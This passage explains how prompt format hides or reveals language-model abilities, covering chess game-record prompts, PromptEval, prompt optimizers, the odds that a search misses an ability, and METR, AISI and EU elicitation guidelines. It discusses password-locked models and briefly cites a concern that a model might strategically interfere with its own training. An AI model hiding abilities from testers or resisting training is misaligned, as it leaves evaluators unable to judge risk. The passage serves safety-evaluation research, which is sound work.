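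A single change to the prompt also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, including cases where two models with nearly equal scores swapped places. Rankings before and after the change correlated at about 0.9 when the change split words or added spaces around punctuation, but at only 0.63 to 0.67 when it added quotation marks or line breaks around a prompt without solved examples.

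Changing the prompt hardly affected strong reasoning models' scores on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results for eight models on 1,037 questions, with no special prompt, with a prompt that described the model as an expert, or with a fixed answer format. None of the models showed a statistically significant difference. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the results also ruled out a difference of 2 points or more in every comparison. The small models' scores varied too much to rule this out.

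The strongest models scored 97% to 99%, so a better prompt could hardly have raised their scores. A worse prompt could still have lowered them, but these three did not. GPT-5's scores were stable here but fell in *Brittlebench*, though the two studies used different questions and different prompt changes. The contrast might suggest that longer reasoning protects a model from such changes, but Romanou and colleagues found only a small benefit when they tested reasoning directly. Under the most harmful word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.4 points when it could write out its steps and 2.8 when it could not.

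Sensitivity therefore seems to have shrunk most for large models that answer ordinary questions in clear prose, where a new layout or paraphrase now usually lowers scores by a few points or less. Better scoring accounts for part of the apparent decline since 2023, as the Llama 2 results show. These studies also did not run the old formats on the new models. A few stray characters can still lower a small open model's score by 20 points.

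The decline also doesn't extend to every kind of task. The reasoning model o4-mini gained 15 points at chess when letters replaced symbols in the board diagram, and Qwen2.5-Math, a base model, scored zero on one math benchmark with an unsuitable template. Results from ordinary benchmarks also may not carry over to safety tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with safety tests, still cites the 76-point spread, but it treats a similar effect in safety testing as something to check, not an established fact.

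### Why a large spread is weaker evidence than the chess games

The benchmark studies isolate the effect of format better than the chess case does, because they compare formats on the same model. If a model scores 50% with one order of examples and 85% with another, the second score shows an ability that the first did not.

But a spread can be large just because the worst format does very badly. If a model scored 4% on a two-way choice, few people would conclude that it couldn't do the task, because guessing would score about 50%. Most other formats would also have shown the ability. In chess, the bad format was ordinary conversation, so users had good reason to believe that OpenAI's models could barely play. The discovery was that the best score was far higher than people had expected, which a spread doesn't measure.

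A high score is also harder to get by accident in chess than in a task with two or four possible answers. In such a task, a bias toward one label can raise or lower the score a great deal without any change in the model's ability. A chess player has to choose well from many legal moves, dozens of times in a row, so favoring one answer would not win many games. Scoring mistakes are also easier to find in chess, because anyone can replay the games and separate illegal moves from unfinished text, as Acher did.

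When hundreds of formats are tried, the highest score is partly due to luck, so it needs another test on new questions before it counts as evidence of ability. The people who got models to play chess tried several prompts before settling on a game record, but the result then held up with other users, opponents and headers.

There was good reason to expect a game record to work, because it resembles the text from which models learn chess. Nobody has a comparable explanation for why a space works better than a colon in one task and worse in another, or why the better choice changes with the model. Without such an explanation, a large spread in scores may show that a particular score is unreliable, but it does little to identify which other abilities the model might have.

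## How can a tester search for a hidden ability, and what does a failed search show?

A search for a better prompt format can take anywhere from a few minutes of thought to weeks of work with a model's parameters. Search methods also differ in the access they need and the formats they can cover. Coverage matters most when a search finds nothing, because an untried format might still have worked.

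### Starting from the training data

The method that takes the least compute is to ask what kind of document would contain a correct answer and then write the beginning of that document. For a chess move, that document is a game record. The new prompt takes no more compute to run than the old one, but the tester has to know or guess what was in the model's training data. OpenAI's researchers knew that GPT-4's training data included game records, while Slatton tried the same format only after another user suggested it.

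Many tasks have no such obvious document. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find the flaw in a business plan. A good answer might appear in an investor's letter, a consultant's report or a forum post, and the tester would write a different prompt for each.

This method works best through a completion interface. Anyone with suitable hardware can set one up for an openly available base model, but the provider of a closed model decides whether to offer one. A tester who has only a chat service can ask the model to repeat the document before continuing it, which improved GPT-4o's chess play.

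Few-shot examples work in a chat too, but someone has to supply correct solutions, and every prompt becomes longer and more expensive. Examples can also lower scores. Lesort and colleagues tested a method on their chess puzzles that only added solved examples, which lengthened the prompt from 55 characters to about 4,600. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 31.7% to 23.2%, a loss larger than any gain in the study. The examples gave a move with no reasoning before it, which may have made Luna reason less.

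### A hundred prompts for the price of two

A tester who doesn't know which prompt might reveal an ability can write many and compare them, but trying every prompt on every question takes a lot of computation. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes PromptEval, a method that reduces this computation by trying each prompt template on a small share of the questions and estimating the results for the rest.

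In its basic form, PromptEval gives every template a quality t and every question a difficulty d, and assumes that

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − t))

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the template and the question as the two players. If t and d are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If t is 1 higher than d, the chance is 73%.

PromptEval first spreads the available answers evenly, so that each template gets about as many questions as any other and each question appears with about as many templates. It then finds the values of t and d that best fit the results. A template that happened to get hard questions therefore doesn't look worse than it is. Finally, the method combines the real answers with predictions for the missing ones. Suppose a template got 12 of 20 questions right, and the formula predicts an average of 66% on the other 980. Its estimated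 score is

(12 + 0.66 × 980) / 1,000 = 65.9%

Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated how scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, were distributed over 100 prompt templates, using only the compute needed to test two templates in full.

The PromptEval paper suggests the 95% quantile of scores across prompt templates as a measure of what an expert prompt writer could achieve. This is a sensible summary of ordinary prompt sensitivity, but it could miss a hidden ability. Among 100 templates, the 95% quantile is the sixth-best score, so if only one template brought out the ability, the figure wouldn't change. The basic formula also assumes that the same questions are hard under every template. A game record might break this assumption by helping with positions from real games but not artificial ones. PromptEval also can only compare templates that someone has already written.

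A hidden ability is in one respect easier to find than the best of several similar templates, though, because the tester is looking for a large jump in accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 10%, it will get at least 10 of 20 questions right by luck less than once in 100,000 attempts. It therefore makes sense to try many very different formats on a few questions each, then use new questions to retest any format that stands out.

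### Six optimizers and eight models

Automatic prompt optimization leaves the writing to software, which proposes a prompt, scores it on practice problems and uses the result to propose another. Lesort and colleagues compared six such methods:

- BootstrapFewShot runs the model on practice puzzles and puts some of the puzzles it solved into the prompt as examples.
- BootstrapRandomSearch tries random sets of such examples and keeps the best set.
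- COPRO has a second model rewrite the instruction, keeps the versions that score best and has them rewritten again.
- MIPROv2 has a second model write instructions, collects examples too, and searches for the best combination.
- SIMBA runs the model several times on the same puzzles, compares its successes with its failures, and adds a rule or an example.
- GEPA gives a second model written comments on the mistakes. It keeps several prompts at a time, each of which does best on some of the puzzles.

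They tried the methods on eight models, three times each, and tested the results on 559 new puzzles. A model had to find every move of a puzzle to solve it. The table gives each model's average score with the starting prompt and with its best method. The last column gives the average reply length under the starting prompt.

| Model | Start | Best method | Any significant gain? | Tokens per reply |
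|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.7% (SIMBA) | No | 8,227 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | No improvement | No | 1,529 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% (SIMBA) | Yes | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% (GEPA) | Yes | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% (GEPA) | No | 12 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% (GEPA) | Yes | 15 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% (GEPA) | Yes | Writes no text |
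| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% (SIMBA) | No | 12 |

Four models improved significantly with at least one method, and the largest gain was Flash Lite's 7.57 points, or about 42 puzzles. GEPA was the most dependable method, raising the average score of six models. BootstrapFewShot and MIPROv2 lowered scores more often than they raised them.

Lesort and colleagues made more than 40 comparisons without correcting for the number, so about two should look significant by chance. They found 14 significant gains, so most of these are probably real. However, their tests only account for score variation between runs on the same puzzles. DeepSeek's gain is ten puzzles and might disappear on a new set.

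It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from hidden skill. The second model was always Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55.4% of the puzzles itself, far more than any model in the table. If it wrote chess advice into the prompt, the weaker model may have scored better because it learned from that advice.

The search was cheap, at about $800 for the whole study, or roughly $5 for each optimization or baseline run. At the prices Lesort and colleagues report, one pass through the test puzzles costs about 24 cents with Flash Lite and $2.76 with Luna, because Luna generates much more text.

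The improved prompts did not reliably help other models. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt found for each of seven models and tried it on the others. Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. Flash Lite's prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models, while Jev's prompt raised the scores of all seven.

Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek's score to 17.6%, above the 16.3% reached by the best of the six methods when they searched on DeepSeek directly. Eighteen runs of automatic search had missed a better prompt, which a search meant for a weaker model produced by accident. The difference is small, but it illustrates why the best score so far is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

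Better puzzle scores did not clearly lead to better play. Lesort and colleagues tested the three text-writing models whose puzzle scores had improved, before and after prompt optimization. Each model played up to ten moves against Stockfish from each of ten starting positions, three times per position. None lost significantly less value per move with the new prompt. The models may still have improved. Qwen's median loss per move fell from 0.71 to 0.48 pawns, and Stockfish checkmated it in 9 of 30 games instead of 14. A moderate gain would have been hard to detect because a few disastrous moves dominated the averages for Qwen and DeepSeek.

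Every prompt in the search also gave the position as a FEN, along with the side to move and a list of legal moves, and the examples had the same layout. The optimizers could change only the instruction and the examples, so none of the 141 runs tried a bare game record, the format that had brought out chess ability in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Lesort and colleagues say early experiments confirmed that FEN worked well for their models, but they give no figures. They weren't looking for hidden chess skill, and their results can't rule it out in any of the eight models.

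### When to stop

Suppose that a share p of all possible formats would bring out an ability, and that a tester picks formats at random. The probability that n tries all fail is

P(all fail) = (1 − p)^n

If 1% of prompt formats unlock an ability, a tester who tries 100 formats at random has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing it. If 1,000 users then try one random format each, the chance that they all miss it is about 1 in 23,000, so at least one of them will almost certainly find it.

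| Share of formats that work | 100 tries all fail | 1,000 tries all fail | Tries needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | About 30,000 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the share of formats that work, so after 100 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of formats work.

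In real searches, testers don't pick formats at random. They try what worked before, and many of their prompts are variations on one idea. For example, a hundred chat messages that begin with different descriptions of a chess grandmaster may all fail because they are chat messages.

Suppose that formats come in families, that 1% of the families work, and that all the formats in a family succeed or fail together. A tester whose 100 tries all belong to one family has a 99% chance of missing the ability. If the tries cover ten families, the chance is still 90%. Users also copy each other, so a discovery is no longer nearly certain even with many of them. If 1,000 users try only 50 families between them, there is a 61% chance that they all fail. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a search was, and the number of different kinds of format is more useful. By that measure,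 the 141 optimization runs covered only one way of presenting a chess position.

A tester who knows how base models learn, however, might try a game record first, so the share of working formats among their guesses could be far above 1%. This is probably why users found the chess ability of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in less than a day, as they had already been experimenting with game records on other models.

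Someone also has to notice a success and report it. An illegal chess move or a checkmate is easy to recognize, but a user who gets an unusually good answer about chemistry may not realize how good it is, and a malicious user who does may not tell anyone. So an ability may go unreported even if many users could have found it.

### What a failure is worth

Before releasing a model, a company may want to show that the model can't do something dangerous. If the model completes the task in a test, it has the ability, provided the prompt didn't supply the solution and the tester has ruled out luck and memorized answers. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, advises evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorization before they exclude a task with a high score.

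A failed test can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't find the right format. Testing before release therefore gives only a lower bound on what users may later get from the model. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have brought out previously unseen abilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on the probability m that the search would miss an ability that is really there. If h is the probability, before the search, that the model has the ability, then after a failed search the probability is

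h × m / (h × m + 1 − h)

If a tester starts with a 20% probability that a model has a hidden ability, the effect of a failed search depends on how likely the search was to miss it. When 1% of prompt formats unlock the ability, 100 random tries have a 37% chance of missing it, so a failed search lowers the probability to 8.5%. If all 100 tries come from one family of formats that work or fail together, the chance of missing it is 99%, and the probability only falls to 19.8%. A search that misses just one ability in 20 would lower the probability to 1.2%. A failed search is therefore good evidence that the ability is absent only if there is some reason to think the search would have found it.

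Testers can roughly estimate m by hiding an ability on purpose. A team tries to recover the locked skill from a password-locked model without knowing the password, and repeating this with many models and tasks shows how often the team fails. METR recommends password-locked models as one way to check an evaluation. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely a deliberate lock resembles whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model, but it is better than counting prompts.

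### Are dangerous abilities different?

One could reply that this argument is too pessimistic because a dangerous task is usually much longer than a chess move. The hardest level of METR's (2024) protocol for evaluating autonomous models contains tasks that would take a person 64 to 256 hours. One example is to find a vulnerability in a network, write a worm that exploits it, and turn the network into a botnet (a group of hijacked computers). Changing the format of a prompt will not give a model the knowledge or planning ability this requires.

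That is partly right. METR's guidelines list failures that a new layout probably won't fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea. But long tasks can also make format more important, because errors add up. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model with a 95% chance of getting each step right finishes 0.6% of the time. If a better format raises that chance to 99.5%, the model finishes 61% of the time, even though the format has only made small errors rarer and added no knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's large gain from a different harness on the long games of ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with this. The harness also changed what the model could remember, but an attacker could do that too.

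Some dangerous abilities also don't require a long task, so task length doesn't protect against them. METR's protocol explicitly leaves out models that help a person create a pandemic by giving advice or technical insights, and a single good answer might be enough to provide that help.

Another reply is that newer models depend less on format. Good evidence from ordinary use supports this. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than 2 points from padding or paraphrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro plays strong chess from a FEN. The results of Lesort and colleagues also fit. Muse Spark and Luna, the two models that reasoned at length, did not gain significantly from any optimizer, while four of the six that answered almost immediately did. Reasoning may already provide much of the benefit of a better prompt.

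Two models are a small sample, though, and two of the six quick models didn't improve either. More importantly, studies of prompt sensitivity measure the effects of typical changes, and a hidden ability may need a very unusual one. If 1 format in 1,000 doubled a model's score, the average over all formats would hardly move, and a test with a dozen paraphrases would almost certainly miss it. Stability on familiar benchmarks is also mostly evidence about tasks that companies train their models to handle well in a chat. Nobody has shown that it extends to skills that a model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it, as may have happened with chess. So this reply gives reason to think large format effects are less likely in new models, but it can't rule them out for a particular ability.

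Testers can fine-tune the model instead of guessing the right prompt. Fine-tuning often recovered the hidden abilities of password-locked models, which are trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. A careful fine-tuning run that fails is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than a hundred failed prompts are.

A failed search doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, even if the search included fine-tuning. GPT-3.5's chess play still depended on the prompt format after fine-tuning, although that training may have been too weak. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* cites researcher Evan Hubinger's earlier concern that a model might strategically interfere with its own training, but expects more ordinary failures. A model might do a task best with a strategy that no human would use, so training it to imitate human solutions could make it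 worse. The training may also need more examples than anyone has. This limits tests for dangerous abilities, because people may be unable to demonstrate those that exceed human skill, and testers may not want to write out solutions for the rest.

Fine-tuning also takes more resources. Testers need either the model's parameters or a provider's training service, along with a set of correct solutions or a way to grade attempts. If fine-tuning succeeds, they must also work out whether it revealed an existing skill or taught a new one. This distinction may not matter much for a safety test, because if a short, cheap round of training is enough to make a model dangerous, anyone who can fine-tune the model can do the same. It matters more when users can only chat with the model, because they may be unable to use an ability that appears only after training.

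### What guidelines ask of testers

In its 2024 guidelines, METR acknowledges that evaluators can't try everything and focuses on abilities that someone could reach with moderate further work. It notes that if a company releases a model widely, users may try many different approaches. METR says evaluators should at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, let it reason step by step, and give it a way to manage long tasks.

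The evaluator then practices on one set of tasks, reads the model's failures and sorts them into three types. A *spurious* failure, such as a refusal or a program that cuts off the instructions, has little to do with ability and has an easy, general fix. The evaluator should fix these even in the final test, or count the attempt as a success. A *real* failure has no obvious fix. The evaluator should try hard to fix these on the practice tasks, but not in the final test. *Tradeoffs* are failures with an easy fix that might cause problems elsewhere, and METR allows evaluators to treat them as either spurious or real.

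Chess failures can be hard to sort into spurious and real. METR lists failure to follow simple formatting as spurious, so an evaluator would correct a good move written in the wrong notation. But it lists difficulty with using earlier information as a real failure, and a chat model's errors about where the pieces are look like that kind. An evaluator following the guidelines could therefore have recorded such errors by one of OpenAI's 2023 chat models as a limit of the model, when prompting it with a game record might have removed them. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and says it has not confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure are distinct.

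Other checks in the guidelines might have caught the mistake. A low success rate on easy tasks, such as GPT-4o's 3 wins in 71 games against random moves, may mean that something is wrong with the elicitation. Evaluators should also state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to do so. This second attempt is the most useful check on a failed search, because the new team may start from a different kind of format.

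METR estimates that a small team could carry out its whole protocol in about a month with a few million dollars. It still wants companies to raise the score to account for what later elicitation might add. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist posted on a forum, similarly says that testers should allow many attempts where an attacker could make them, read the transcripts to find and fix spurious failures, and if possible train the model on similar tasks. It also says that companies should give outside evaluators a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and remove any filters that act while the model is running.

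Testers at the British government's AI Security Institute also work from a checklist, summarized in the institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot study and keep test data separate from the data they use to develop prompts. They should try every prompting technique that could improve performance. They also report negative results, so colleagues can see which formats have already failed. The institute says elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, as Lesort and colleagues found with their optimized prompts.

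It also cites research that estimates elicitation improves a model about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. This gives some idea of how large a safety margin might need to be. The estimate covers prompts, tools, repeated attempts and software that guides the model through a task, so prompt format alone probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) contains rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to use elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering, that are at least state of the art and minimize the risk of underestimating a model. They must also at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and test it with tools and software like those it will have when deployed.

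The comparison with misusers is a practical standard because it doesn't require anyone to search all possible prompts. But it is about how skilled an attacker is, and the number of attackers also matters because more tries raise the chance that one succeeds. A thousand less skilled users may together try formats that one expert team never considered. The Code covers some of this risk by requiring companies to keep monitoring a model after release.

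Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most risks, about the month that METR estimated. Evaluators should also have the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores, and, where appropriate, information about relevant training data. This information may be the most valuable for finding hidden abilities, because an evaluator who knows which documents a model learned from can guess the right format much more quickly. The Code doesn't specifically mention access to the base model or to a completion interface.

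Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview states that the European Commission can enforce the rules for these models from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the Code's requirement with the elicitation that eight companies had reported, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It recorded flexible limits on answer length in cyberattack tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both give a model more chances to succeed, and five attempts will probably reveal an ability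 that appears in one attempt out of three. But if the ability depends on a different kind of prompt, all five attempts can fail because they use the wrong kind.
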